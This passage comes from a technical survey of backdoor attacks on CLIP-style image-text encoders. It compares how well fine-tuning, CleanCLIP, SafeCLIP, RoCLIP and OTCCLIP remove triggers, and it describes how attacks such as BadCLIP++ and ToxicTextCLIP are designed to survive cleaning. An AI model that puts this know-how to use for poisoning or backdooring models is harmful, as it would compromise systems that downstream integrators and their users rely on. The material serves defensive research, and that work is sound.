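With the Blended trigger, labelled fine-tuning reduced the average distance between the vectors of an image and its triggered copy from 1.62 to 0.71, or from 79° to 50° as an angle. This closed about three quarters of the gap in distance to a model trained on clean data, which has an angle of 37°. CleanCLIP reduced the angle further, to 44°, but this trigger still succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 0% after labelled fine-tuning. The attack only works if the trigger moves the vector into the region the classifier labels "banana", so an equally long move in another direction does not help the attacker.

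The gap between 0.71 and 0.4 could be a remnant of the backdoor, but the 0.4 comes from a model trained only on captions. Bansal and colleagues give no distance for a clean model after the same labelled fine-tuning, which might make any encoder more sensitive to the noise that the Blended trigger mixes into the picture. They also measured only this trigger, so the figures are weak evidence about patch triggers.

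The success rate counts only the triggered pictures that the model labels "banana", and the experiment does not include accuracy on triggered pictures. A rate of 0% therefore does not show that the model names those pictures correctly. In the warehouse, a trigger that no longer makes the model label a pallet jack as a floor marking might still make it label the jack as something else that the safety filter ignores.

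### A frozen encoder with a new classifier

Many integrators leave the encoder frozen and train only a small classifier, which takes little compute and few labels. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) built an attack for this case in *BadEncoder*. They altered the image encoder of the public CLIP model so that it gave any picture with a white square in the corner nearly the same vector as a chosen picture of the target class. They then froze the encoder and trained a classifier with two hidden layers on clean labelled images. The table gives the results in per cent for traffic signs (GTSRB), everyday objects (STL10) and house numbers (SVHN).

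| Task | ASR, backdoored encoder | ASR, original encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Clean accuracy, original encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 99.33 | 5.37 | 82.14 | 82.36 |
| STL10 | 99.81 | 10.00 | 96.69 | 97.09 |
| SVHN | 99.99 | 20.79 | 70.27 | 70.60 |

The original encoder's rates are above zero because this version of the ASR includes pictures that really show the target class.

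The attack can fail to produce the label the attacker wants, however. On a smaller encoder, Jia and colleagues tried three different pictures of trucks as the reference. One gave a success rate of 99.7%, but the other two gave 11.6% and 0.2% because the new classifier did not recognise them as trucks. Even with those two pictures, the triggered images presumably still got nearly the same vector as the reference, so the classifier would have given most of them the same wrong label, though not the one the attacker wanted. Something similar may explain the probes that Carlini and Terzis found to be safe.

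Later tests suggest that such escapes are not typical. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) reproduced five published CLIP backdoors and kept each model frozen while varying how a downstream system used it. For four of the five, including BadEncoder and the attack by Carlini and Terzis, a classifier trained on the frozen image features gave the attacker's answer for nearly every triggered picture. The exception was an attack that poisons only captions. For three of the four, the paper also tested combinations of poisoned and clean encoders. The attack success rate was above 99.9% with a poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, but about 10% with the reverse, which is chance on a ten-class task. In these three attacks, the backdoor was therefore in the image encoder, which an integrator keeps when it discards the text encoder.

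BadEncoder is much easier to remove when the encoder is also trained, apparently because the attack relies on a frozen encoder. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned all the weights of a small BadEncoder model on STL10. The attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 12.7% after one epoch, close to the 10.4% that Jia and colleagues had measured on this task for an encoder without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues likewise found BadEncoder the easiest backdoor to remove from the public CLIP model, even with the plain contrastive loss.

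Sha and colleagues had less success when the supplier delivered a complete backdoored classifier and the user replaced only its last layer before training the whole model. In one test, the BadNet attack's success rate was still 22.1% after 100 epochs, down from 94.5%. Repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate cut the attack's success rate to 9.6% within three epochs. They conclude that high learning rates make a model forget triggers and low ones preserve its accuracy, which fits the high learning rate in the ImageNet experiment.

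### LoRA and other small updates

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning lies between these cases because it changes the encoder's behaviour but leaves most of its weights unchanged. Li and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune backdoored CLIP models on five labelled datasets, with 16 images per class and 20 epochs. The attacker had prepared the backdoor with ImageNet and had never seen the user's data. The table shows the ASR in per cent for two ordinary backdoors.

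| User's dataset | BadNet, before | BadNet, after | Blended, before | Blended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.16 | 4.49 | 99.96 | 28.72 |
| Flowers102 | 99.51 | 20.58 | 99.89 | 32.89 |
| Food101 | 99.83 | 40.15 | 98.75 | 44.80 |
| OxfordPets | 99.40 | 56.98 | 99.02 | 86.15 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.92 | 63.58 | 99.18 | 64.57 |

LoRA weakened both backdoors on every dataset, but only BadNet on Caltech101 came close to being removed. The results varied so much between datasets that an integrator could not use the result on one to predict the result on its own images. The number of classes does not explain the variation, since OxfordPets has few and SUN397 has many, and Li and colleagues offer no other explanation.

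Whether the backdoor survived depended heavily on the attacker's data. In a second round, the attacker prepared the backdoor with half of a dataset's classes and the user fine-tuned on the other half. BadNet then kept a success rate of 69–99%, averaging 82%, compared with 37% in the table. A backdoor is therefore more likely to survive fine-tuning when the integrator's pictures resemble a public dataset than when they are unusual.

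The experiment can't show whether these backdoors survived because of LoRA, since it never tested full fine-tuning against BadNet or Blended. The small number of pictures may have contributed. However, Bansal and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 0% with only five pictures per class when they trained every weight, although their model was much weaker and lost a lot of accuracy.

Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning method for their own attack, Dormant Backdoor, which they designed to activate through fine-tuning. Its success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning, and after LoRA it was above 99% on all five datasets. The results on Caltech101, with the attacker holding the other half of the classes, were as follows.

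| What the user trained | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All weights | 96.50% |
| LoRA adapters | 99.52% |
| Bias terms only (BitFit) | 95.93% |
| Learned prompt vectors | 94.14% |
| Normalisation layers only | 98.95% |

Training all the weights or raising the learning rate tenfold made almost no difference here, and the higher learning rate left 95.7%. The tests favour the attacker in one respect, because the target was always the first class in the user's dataset. A supplier who knew nothing about the task could not be sure that its target would be among the user's classes.

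### Full fine-tuning against backdoors built to last

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, tested full fine-tuning more thoroughly, using several encoders and changing the dataset. They prepared backdoors with RESISC, a collection of aerial photographs, and then fine-tuned every weight on another, UC Merced. The target was "parking lot", a class in both. They report a strict ASR that counts a picture only if the trigger changes the model's answer from something else to the target.

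By that measure, full fine-tuning did well against three earlier targeted attacks, even though they were designed to survive it. All three ended below 1% on CLIP and between 0.1% and 18% on a ResNet-50. Jin and colleagues point out that such attacks assumed the user would freeze part of the encoder or have data similar to the attacker's. In its designers' own tests, one of the three had dropped from 99% to 0% when all layers were trained.

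Jin and colleagues' own attack, which drops those assumptions, kept 87% on the ResNet-50, 49% on CLIP and 40% on DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. The CLIP figure varied a good deal between runs, with a confidence interval of ±17 points. They think CLIP is harder to attack because clean fine-tuning shifts its vectors further. A single LoRA run that updated 2.5% of the parameters of a small ResNet-18 left a conventional ASR of 55%.

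This attacker has to guess the integrator's task and find some pictures for it. A wrong guess can defeat the attack. With a backdoor prepared for photographed house numbers, the strict success rate was 45% when the user fine-tuned on house numbers and 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, although the ten classes were the same. This helps an integrator with unusual pictures. But warehouses look much alike, so a supplier that sells to warehouse companies could probably guess the task easily.

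More fine-tuning data may help remove a backdoor even when the task is familiar. *Context is the Key* (2024), a study of vision transformers that infer a task from example images, found that backdoors weakened further as the user fine-tuned on more data, including data unlike the attacker's. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor in simple tasks, such as erasing rain from a picture, but the study suggests complex tasks need more retraining.

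### When the pictures come from another domain

A trigger might also fail because the integrator's pictures look different from the attacker's, whatever the training does. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, using OpenFlamingo, a model that writes captions. They used an image generator to redraw the training pictures in an expressionist or a realistic style, added triggers to 5% of the examples, and fine-tuned the layers that connect vision and language. They then tested the model on ordinary photographs from two collections.

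On these photographs, BadNet's success rate was 8–23% and WaNet's was below 1%, while Blended's stayed at 97–99%. Adding 10% of the pictures in the original style to the training data was enough for BadNet to recover. Liang and colleagues conclude that distinctive triggers that do not depend on particular data or a particular model carry over best.

In this study, the poison was in the fine-tuning data, and no clean fine-tuning followed. This is closer to the case of a company that buys a finished vision-language model and uses it unchanged on its own pictures. The study therefore cannot show whether an integrator's fine-tuning on its own images would remove a backdoor.

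It does raise a doubt about the other experiments, because a low success rate on a new dataset could come from the change of pictures instead of the training. The success rates from before fine-tuning resolve this doubt for the LoRA results. BadNet worked on 91% of the triggered Caltech101 pictures before LoRA and on 4.5% afterwards, so the training must have caused most of the fall. The two studies' results also differ from those of the CleanCLIP experiments on which triggers last. Blended outlasted BadNet on all five datasets under LoRA and under the change of style, while in the CleanCLIP experiments patches were the harder triggers to remove with small amounts of captioned data.

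### When labelled fine-tuning has worked

The near-complete removals all come from image classifiers whose whole encoder was trained on clean labels, and where the attacker had either used a standard trigger or prepared for a different kind of user. High learning rates helped where researchers examined them. An integrator that wants the ImageNet result would need to unfreeze the encoder, use a higher learning rate than it otherwise might, and have enough varied images to recover the accuracy lost in the process. Fifty images per class were enough for a small CLIP model, but the number needed for a large one is unknown.

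An integrator can choose which weights to train, the learning rate and the data, but not the attack. The two backdoors designed to withstand later fine-tuning still succeeded 40% to 97% of the time after every weight was trained, when the attacker had anticipated the task or held similar data. The experiments also do not extend to the warehouse model, because none of them fine-tuned a backdoored model of that kind on clean data. The warehouse model answers in words and has a projector and a language model behind its image encoder.

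## SafeCLIP and RoCLIP, which protect a model during pre-training

CleanCLIP and labelled fine-tuning both start from a finished model. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP come in earlier: a developer uses them while training CLIP from scratch on data that may contain poisoned pairs, to stop a backdoor from forming. Researchers sometimes list all three as cleansing methods. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, introduce them that way, although they explain later in the paper that RoCLIP and SafeCLIP train from scratch. (Safe-CLIP, with a hyphen, is a separate method for removing unsafe content.)

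For an integrator the difference is practical, because SafeCLIP needs the whole pre-training dataset and enough computing power to train on it.

### RoCLIP's caption matching

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) introduced RoCLIP in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. The method alters images and captions throughout training, for example by cropping images and swapping words. In every third epoch, it also pairs each image with the caption whose vector is closest to the image's, drawn from a changing pool of about 2% of the dataset, instead of using the image's own caption. A picture of a deer with a false caption about a truck will then probably get a caption about something other than trucks, which interrupts the false association. A correctly captioned deer usually gets another caption about deer or similar animals, though often a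 less exact one.

This works only if the poisoned image has not yet moved close to its false captions. Yang and colleagues report that poisoned pairs become similar more slowly than clean pairs early in training, but Bansal and colleagues found that poisoned pairs become similar much faster. The type of attack may explain the disagreement. The RoCLIP paper illustrates its matching with 15 copies of one deer picture without a trigger, while Bansal and colleagues put triggers on 1,500 different images. A repeated trigger is probably easier to learn.

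RoCLIP lowered the attack success rate from 78% to 0% when 150 of a million training pairs from CC3M contained triggered images. Its caption matching may not account for most of that drop. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, altering the images and captions alone cut the rate from 42.3% to 0.33%, and matching alone cut it to 0.67%. The trigger in the main test was always in the top left corner, where random cropping can easily remove it.

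### SafeCLIP step by step

RoCLIP still trains on the original pairs in two epochs out of three. The same researchers concluded that this exposes the model to too much poisoned data. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) found that after one epoch of ordinary CLIP training with 0.01% of the pairs poisoned, image–caption similarity could no longer separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. SafeCLIP therefore tries to identify suspicious pairs before the CLIP loss has had much effect.

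SafeCLIP begins with five epochs in which the image encoder trains only on images and the text encoder only on captions. If an attacker has given a picture of a cat a caption about a plane, the picture's vector ends up near those of other cat pictures and the caption's near those of other plane captions. The loss resembles CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss, except that it replaces the vector of each image or caption with its nearest neighbour from a pool. Without this replacement, images with the same trigger could form a tight cluster of their own.

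SafeCLIP then trains the model for one pass over all the pairs with the CLIP loss, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This is enough for the model to link large groups, such as cat pictures and cat captions, but not to learn the exceptions. SafeCLIP classed 12.3% of the poisoned pairs as safe without this pass, 0.09% after one pass and 6.8% after two.

To divide the pairs, SafeCLIP computes the similarity *s* of each image with its own caption and fits a mixture of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to these values. The probability that a pair belongs to the distribution with the higher mean is

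$$p=\frac{\pi_h\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_h,\sigma_h^2)}{\pi_h\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_h,\sigma_h^2)+\pi_l\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_l,\sigma_l^2)}$$

where h and l stand for the higher and lower distributions, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and π is the share of pairs in each. A pair is safe if p is above 0.9 and risky otherwise. Suppose the means are 0.4 and 0.1, both standard deviations are 0.1 and the shares are equal. A pair with a similarity of 0.35 then has a p of about 0.95 and counts as safe, while one with a similarity of 0.30 has a p of about 0.82 and counts as risky.

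The threshold is strict, so most clean pairs start out in the risky set too. In a dataset of a million pairs, the safe set began with 11.4% of the data and contained, on average, less than one of the 500 poisoned pairs. A threshold of 0.5 would have made the safe set about four times as large, but its poison rate would have been 17 times as high.

From then on, SafeCLIP uses a different loss for each set:

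$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(\text{safe pairs, altered})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{unimodal}}(\text{risky pairs})$$

The images and captions of risky pairs still train their own encoders, but the model never learns to match them with each other. After each epoch, SafeCLIP recomputes the similarities and enlarges the safe set by one percentage point of the dataset. This update can also remove a poisoned pair that had entered the safe set. In a 64-epoch run, the safe set grew to 80% of a million pairs, and the BadNet attack still had a success rate of 0%.

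### Results and their limits

Yang and colleagues trained models with and without SafeCLIP for 48 epochs. They poisoned 0.05% of the pairs for BadNet and 0.15% for the other attacks. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent, first for ordinary CLIP training and then for SafeCLIP.

| Attack | CC3M, 3 million pairs | CC3M, 1 million pairs | MSCOCO, 80,000 pairs | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
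| BadNet | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 31.0 → 0 | 1.3 → 0 |
| Blended | 100 → 0.3 | 99.3 → 0 | 95.3 → 2 | 90.3 → 5 |
| WaNet | 96 → 0 | 96.3 → 0 | 7.6 → 0 | 18.6 → 0 |
| Label-consistent | 58.3 → 0 | 71.0 → 0 | 71.6 → 0 | 28.6 → 0 |

A few of these zeros mean little, because BadNet on Visual Genome and WaNet on MSCOCO hardly worked even without a defence. The results on CC3M are much stronger evidence. Across ten image-classification datasets, zero-shot accuracy was on average 0.9 percentage points higher with SafeCLIP than with ordinary training. RoCLIP stopped most of the same attacks, but its accuracy was 9.7 points lower. (In the earlier RoCLIP paper the loss of accuracy was much smaller, but there the matching took place every third epoch instead of every second.)

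SafeCLIP also seems to protect an integrator who later trains a classifier on the frozen encoder. In one test, the attacker put triggers on images of the target class and left their captions correct, so that training on images alone might teach the backdoor. The attack had a 0% success rate against a linear probe on the resulting encoder.

The largest of these datasets has 3 million pairs, while the public CLIP model was trained on 400 million. None of these studies tested SafeCLIP near that scale. An attacker would probably control a much smaller share of a web-scale dataset, which should make the poisoned pairs easier to keep out, but even a small share could be thousands of pairs.

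### Heavier poisoning and optimal transport

Yang and colleagues caution that when 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned, SafeCLIP could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs after the first stages. In *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested such poisoning rates and proposed a successor, OTCCLIP. They argue that RoCLIP and SafeCLIP can miss mismatches in detail between an image and its caption because both methods compare just one vector for each.

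OTCCLIP compares regions of the image with the words of a caption. Let S be the similarity between region u and word v, and let T be the amount of weight that region u sends to word v. The cost of matching the image with the caption is

$$\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-S_{uv})$$

Each region must distribute all its weight among the words, and each word must receive a fixed share. A small trigger may match the word "banana", but the rest of the picture must also distribute its weight, and a caption about bananas has few words that fit it. The software adds a term that makes the minimum faster to compute. As in RoCLIP, the image then gets the best-matching caption from a pool.

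The table gives attack success rates in per cent with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned in the million-pair dataset and 5% in MSCOCO.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary CLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, 1 million pairs, BadNet | 93.25 | 11.72 | 0 | 0 |
| CC3M, 1 million pairs, Blended | 99.30 | 23.71 | 5.47 | 0.3 |
| MSCOCO, BadNet | 31.0 | 5.63 | 0.33 | 0 |
| MSCOCO, Blended | 92.50 | 43.60 | 36.67 | 0 |

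SafeCLIP did better here than its developers' warning would suggest, except against Blended on MSCOCO. The MSCOCO figures need some caution because BadNet's success rate against ordinary CLIP is 31.0% in both papers, although Zhang and colleagues state a poison rate a hundred times higher. A rate of 5% is far beyond what most attackers could manage, since it would mean poisoning 20 million of the public CLIP model's training pairs.

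The two papers also disagree about how much training time SafeCLIP adds. Yang and colleagues report an increase of about 30%. Zhang and colleagues measured just over four hours per epoch for SafeCLIP, compared with about two for OTCCLIP and under one and a half for RoCLIP. They attribute SafeCLIP's longer time to its training on both the original and the altered copies of the risky data.

### When a method runs at the wrong stage

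CleanCLIP's losses gave little protection when Bansal and colleagues used them in poisoned pre-training. Yang and colleagues had a similar result with 100,000 pairs, 150 of which carried a trigger. The attack success rate was 49% with both CleanCLIP's losses and ordinary CLIP training. In a later paper, they describe this result as an increase, but these figures do not show one.

The likely reason is that CleanCLIP applies both losses at once. Yang and colleagues explain that the self-supervised loss groups the triggered images, and the CLIP loss can then link the whole group to the false captions. SafeCLIP avoids this by first training on images and captions separately, then withholding the CLIP loss from suspicious pairs.

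Applying a pre-training defence to a finished model also works poorly. Singh and colleagues backdoored the public CLIP model, then fine-tuned it with RoCLIP for 24 epochs. BadNet's success rate fell only from 99.2% to 75.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 57.5% to 47.4%. Quadrupling the learning rate lowered the success rate of a striped-patch version of BadNet from 82% to 45%, but left accuracy at only 40.7%.

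RoCLIP is meant for poisoned data, so Singh and colleagues left the 2,000 poisoned pairs among the 400,000 used for fine-tuning. That makes the test harder than CleanCLIP's, which uses clean pairs. But clean data might not have made RoCLIP's caption matching work, because the matching relies on an early stage of training that has already passed. In a backdoored model, a triggered picture is already close to captions about bananas, so a search for the nearest caption is likely to produce the same false match.

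RoCLIP did work against some attacks, reducing Blended's success rate from 99.4% to 1.5% and WaNet's from 99.2% to 2.0%, but accuracy again fell by about ten points. Singh and colleagues suggest that strong image alterations help against random noise because the alterations include similar noise, but BadNet's patch was also random noise and that backdoor mostly survived.

They also tried to adapt SafeCLIP, which they found difficult. On a model with faint stripes as the trigger, their adaptation left clean accuracy at 39% and the attack success rate at 41%. This was one attempt on one attack, so a better adaptation may exist.

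### Triggers in the text

The attacks above all put the trigger in the image, but *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) put it in the caption. The researchers paired pictures of boats with captions that described other things, and added either the rare word "zx" or the sentence "Please return high-quality results." to the captions. Their software chose and rewrote the captions so that they read naturally and varied in wording. For the word trigger, they used 20 pictures with five captions each, or 100 poisoned pairs in a million.

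A model with this backdoor returns images of boats when someone uses a triggered caption to search for an image. The table shows the percentage of these searches in which a boat came first, for models trained on pairs from CC3M.

| Defence | Word trigger | Sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.66 | 98.68 |
| RoCLIP | 48.21 | 91.15 |
| CleanCLIP | 90.66 | 86.63 |
| SafeCLIP | 29.72 | 60.96 |

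Yao and colleagues report that their attack bypasses all three defences. That claim is fair for CleanCLIP, which barely weakened the word trigger even though its loss also covers captions. SafeCLIP removed about two thirds of the word trigger's success, but the backdoor still worked 30% of the time, which is serious given that a clean model put a boat first in only 0.38% of cases. The test may understate SafeCLIP's effect because it lasted 10 epochs, whereas Yang and colleagues trained for 48.

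The risk to an integrator depends on whether the product keeps the text encoder and who writes the text. The warehouse company could write a fixed list of object names itself, which would leave an attacker nowhere to put the trigger. A robot that uses CLIP to find whatever object a user names would be more exposed. If the product discards the text encoder, the risk is probably lower. Xiang and colleagues found that an attack through captions alone did not carry over to classifiers trained on the frozen image features.

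### What an integrator can ask the supplier

An integrator that holds only the weights cannot run SafeCLIP, because it lacks the original training pairs and cannot return the model to the stage before the CLIP loss linked the images to their captions. It can ask whether the supplier used such a defence during pre-training, on how much data, and against which triggers and poison rates the supplier tested the result. For products built on the original public CLIP model, the answer is no, because Radford and colleagues introduced that model in 2021, two years before RoCLIP.

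Even if the supplier answers yes in detail, the defence protects only against poison in the pre-training data. The supplier, or anyone who reposts its weights, could still add a backdoor afterwards. The question is therefore most useful when the integrator trusts the supplier but not the web data used for pre-training, and can confirm that the downloaded file is the one the supplier released.

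## Models and triggers that resist CleanCLIP

CleanCLIP worked best on small models that were trained with the contrastive loss alone and had a simple trigger, such as a patch of noise. A supplied model may differ in both its training loss and its trigger. Several successors of CLIP, including SLIP and DeCLIP, add a self-supervised loss to pre-training to make the model more accurate. An attacker who expects the customer to clean the model can choose a trigger that is likely to survive cleaning.

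### Models pre-trained with a self-supervised loss

Verma and colleagues trained some models with the contrastive loss alone and others with the addition of the self-supervised loss that CleanCLIP uses. They trained on 3 or 6 million image-caption pairs and poisoned 0.05% of them. The attack success rate was above 99% in every model they trained from scratch with the BadNet patch. They compared models of similar accuracy so that a difference in accuracy would not explain a difference in how well CleanCLIP worked.

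They then ran CleanCLIP at 8 to 14 learning rates and picked the most accurate version with an ASR of 5% or below. They counted cleaning as successful only if that version kept the original model's accuracy. The table shows clean accuracy before and after cleaning, or the relative change where the paper reports only that.

| Backdoored model | Contrastive loss alone | With self-supervised loss |
|---|---|---|
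| BadNet, 3 million pairs | 16.00% → 16.49% | 17.04% → 14.16% |
| BadNet, 6 million pairs | 23.76% → 24.04% | 23.86% → 13.05% |
| Label-consistent attack | 10% gain | 16% loss |
| BadNet, vision transformer, 6 million pairs | 30% loss | 41% loss |
| BadNet, added to the public CLIP model | 17% loss | 33% loss |

The models trained with the self-supervised loss did worse in every row of the table, and one lost almost half its accuracy. The loss may not explain the whole difference, because these models also trained with half the batch size and so had twice as many updates per epoch.

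The last two rows show poor results even for models trained without the self-supervised loss. The public CLIP model started at about 60% accuracy, so a relative loss of 17% leaves it at about 50%. Bansal and colleagues had cleaned the same model while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy, but they accepted an ASR of 17%. Lowering the ASR from 17% to 5% may cause much of the additional loss. The small accuracy losses in the first two rows look like a favourable case that an integrator with a stronger model should not expect.

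OpenAI trained the original model in the last row with the contrastive loss alone, and Verma and colleagues added the self-supervised loss when they inserted the backdoor. An integrator therefore can't predict how well CleanCLIP will work from the published description of a model's pre-training, because someone who altered the weights later could have used any loss.

### Is there too little left to learn?

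One explanation is that a model already trained with the cleansing loss has little left to learn from it. Fine-tuning would then change its weights less than those of an ordinary CLIP model, and the backdoor might survive.

Verma and colleagues tested a version of this idea by adding a third loss that the model had never trained on. For this loss, a classifier on top of the image encoder had to sort the cleaning pictures into 1,000 groups. In one variant, the groups came from clustering the encoder's own vectors. In the other, a much stronger model called SigLIP assigned each picture to an ImageNet class, to show the best that clustering could achieve. Neither variant removed the backdoor.

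The search over learning rates also counts against the explanation. If small updates were the only obstacle, a higher learning rate should have overcome it. The weights could evidently move far enough, because the search found versions with a low ASR, but those versions had also lost much of their accuracy. The backdoor in these models seems to depend on features they also need for ordinary images.

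Verma and colleagues conclude that the stronger objective makes the model learn the backdoor more strongly. This fits Yang and colleagues' explanation that CleanCLIP's losses fail during poisoned pre-training because the self-supervised loss groups the triggered images together. An encoder that has learned to recognise the trigger after cropping and colour changes may also be less affected by cleaning that relies on similar changes, although this last point is conjecture.

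The variant with SigLIP's labels resembles the labelled fine-tuning that Bansal and colleagues used to remove all four backdoors. They had trained their models with the contrastive loss alone, so labelled fine-tuning may work less well on a model trained with a stronger objective. The comparison is loose, however, because Verma and colleagues also kept CleanCLIP's two losses and judged the result by its accuracy with captions.

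### Poisoned cleaning data and the stopping problem

The difference between the two kinds of model grew when five of the 100,000 cleaning pairs were poisoned, a tenth of the poison rate in pre-training. Models pre-trained with the contrastive loss alone were left with an ASR of 30–50%. Among those also pre-trained with the self-supervised loss, the model trained on 6 million pairs reached an ASR of 5% only by losing about 80% of its accuracy, and no version of the model trained on 3 million pairs had an ASR below 90%. Over 20 epochs, the model trains on poisoned pairs 100 times in total, relearning the backdoor each time.

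Even with perfectly clean data, an integrator would probably do worse than the right-hand column of the table suggests. With the contrastive loss alone, the last version of a cleaning run was usually a good choice. But in all three runs that Verma and colleagues plotted for a model with the self-supervised loss, the best version came partway through, and further training could lower the accuracy and raise the ASR again.

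An integrator who doesn't know the trigger sees only the clean accuracy, which doesn't show that the backdoor is coming back. Stopping early is no safer, because the right time to stop differs between runs.

### BadCLIP: a trigger close to its target

Cleaning can also fail because of the trigger itself. An ordinary backdoor's trigger is arbitrary, so the model has to learn a connection that nothing in clean data supports. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a trigger that a clean CLIP model already places near the target. If the target is "banana", the clean model places pictures with the trigger close to both captions about bananas and real pictures of bananas.

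Poisoning then only has to change the weights slightly, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. The backdoor is also harder to remove, because training on clean data does little to separate triggered pictures from bananas. In the poisoned model that Bansal and colleagues examined, triggered pictures occupied a separate region, far from real bananas, so CleanCLIP could break up that region without damaging what the model had learned about fruit. A trigger that shares a region with real bananas should be much better protected, since breaking up that region would damage knowledge an integrator wants to keep.

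The results support this reasoning. Liang and colleagues backdoored the public CLIP model and fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs. BadCLIP's success rate fell from 98.8% to 92.5% with the contrastive loss alone and to 89.6% with CleanCLIP. For BadNet, the corresponding results were 64.5% and 17.1%. When they made the trigger close only to the captions, the success rate after CleanCLIP was 74.5%, and when they made it close only to the pictures, it was 65.2%. With both it was 87.6%, so each kind of closeness contributed. (Choosing which pictures to poison accounts for the remaining two points.)

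Cleaning with data from another collection did not help much against BadCLIP either. After CleanCLIP fine-tuning on SBU Captions, BadCLIP attacks still succeeded 87.2% of the time, and the model's accuracy had fallen by about nine percentage points. BadNet's success rate fell to 10.5% in the same test.

An integrator who freezes the encoder and trains a linear probe would also inherit this backdoor. BadCLIP succeeded 99.1% of the time against such a probe on ImageNet, and 66.4% of the time when the encoder was first fine-tuned with CleanCLIP. The other attacks in this test, including BadNet, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. BadNet did succeed 89.8% of the time against the probe that Bansal and colleagues trained. This may be because their encoder learned the backdoor throughout pre-training, while the encoder in this test learned it during a short round of fine-tuning.

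### BadCLIP++ after four kinds of cleaning

In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tried to make the attack less conspicuous and more persistent. Siyuan Liang is the first author of both papers. The new trigger looks like a QR code, and the poisoned captions keep their original wording and add a phrase about the target. The attacker can also steer training towards weights at which small later changes have little effect on the backdoor.

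The table shows attack success rates in per cent on the public CLIP model, before and after cleaning with 100,000 clean pairs. TrojVQA is an attack developed for models that answer questions about pictures. CleanerCLIP extends CleanCLIP with more varied altered examples, and TSC retrains the model in two stages.

| Attack | Before | Contrastive loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
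| BadNet | 97.00 | 64.52 | 17.13 | 38.77 | 93.89 |
| Blended | 99.62 | 57.85 | 18.43 | 14.05 | 96.52 |
| WaNet | 98.37 | 32.45 | 14.24 | 2.05 | 94.08 |
| TrojVQA | 98.25 | 84.50 | 44.30 | 9.16 | 95.25 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 92.50 | 89.60 | 1.61 | 96.57 |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 96.32 | 99.99 |

CleanerCLIP almost completely removed BadCLIP, so a trigger close to its target can survive one cleansing method but not a similar one. BadCLIP++ survived all four cleansing methods, even though they lowered the model's clean accuracy from 58.9% to between 53% and 56%.

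Many of the later paper's results for older attacks match the 2024 paper's to the second decimal, which suggests that the researchers reused them. The two papers therefore do not independently confirm each other. Their linear probe results also differ. BadCLIP's success rate is 99.1% in the 2024 paper but 76.0% in the later one, which reports 87.4% for BadCLIP++.

The new attack also survived in image–text retrieval. After CleanCLIP on MSCOCO, the attacker's target was the top result for 96.6% of triggered queries, compared with 58.9% for BadCLIP and less than 2% for every older attack.

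Liang and colleagues state in their abstract that the attack's success rate stays above 99.90% across nineteen defences, but their results include several exceptions. CleanerCLIP reduced the success rate to 96.3%, RoCLIP to 97.1% and SafeCLIP to 0.4%. However, SafeCLIP left the model with only 15% accuracy. The same procedure reduced the accuracy of a model with no backdoor from 60% to 21%, so SafeCLIP had damaged the whole model. Singh and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to apply SafeCLIP to a finished model.

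### The claim that clean training helps the backdoor

A training step on clean data weakens a backdoor, to first order, only if the clean gradient and the backdoor's gradient point in opposing directions. Liang and colleagues offer a proof that for BadCLIP++ they do not. Let m be the distance between the average vector of real target pictures and the average vector of other pictures. Let ε be the largest allowed distance between the average triggered picture and the average target picture. The number κ measures how unevenly the network turns changes in its weights into changes in its vectors, and equals 1 if it does so evenly. The theorem is that if

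$$m > \kappa\,\varepsilon$$

then the inner product of the two gradients is zero or positive. A sufficiently small clean step will then not make the backdoor less reliable.

In the proof, clean training pushes pictures of bananas away from pictures of everything else. If the triggered pictures lie close enough to the bananas, they move in the same direction. If m is 0.8, the average triggered picture may be up to 0.8 away from the average banana picture when κ is 1, but must be within 0.08 when κ is 10. The proof assumes that κ is finite, but the paper reports no measured value, so it is hard to tell how strict the condition is for a real network.

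The proof also represents the clean gradient as a push from the other classes towards the target class. This simplification is reasonable when the training data contain many bananas. A warehouse dataset may contain none, in which case there is no obvious reason to expect clean training to push in this direction.

The result also assumes that fine-tuning keeps the weights in a region where the triggered pictures still match their captions closely. Liang and colleagues write that two terms in the training loss enforce this in practice, but those terms are part of the attacker's training, and the integrator's fine-tuning doesn't include them. A low learning rate might keep the weights nearby for a while, but nothing guarantees it over thousands of steps. The result also covers only the backdoor's loss after a single step, so it doesn't guarantee any success rate after a full training run.

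They found only slight agreement between the clean and backdoor gradients. They measured it as the cosine of the angle between the two, using only the stages at which the triggered pictures were already close to the target.

| Model | Average cosine | Batches with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 0.035 | 75% |
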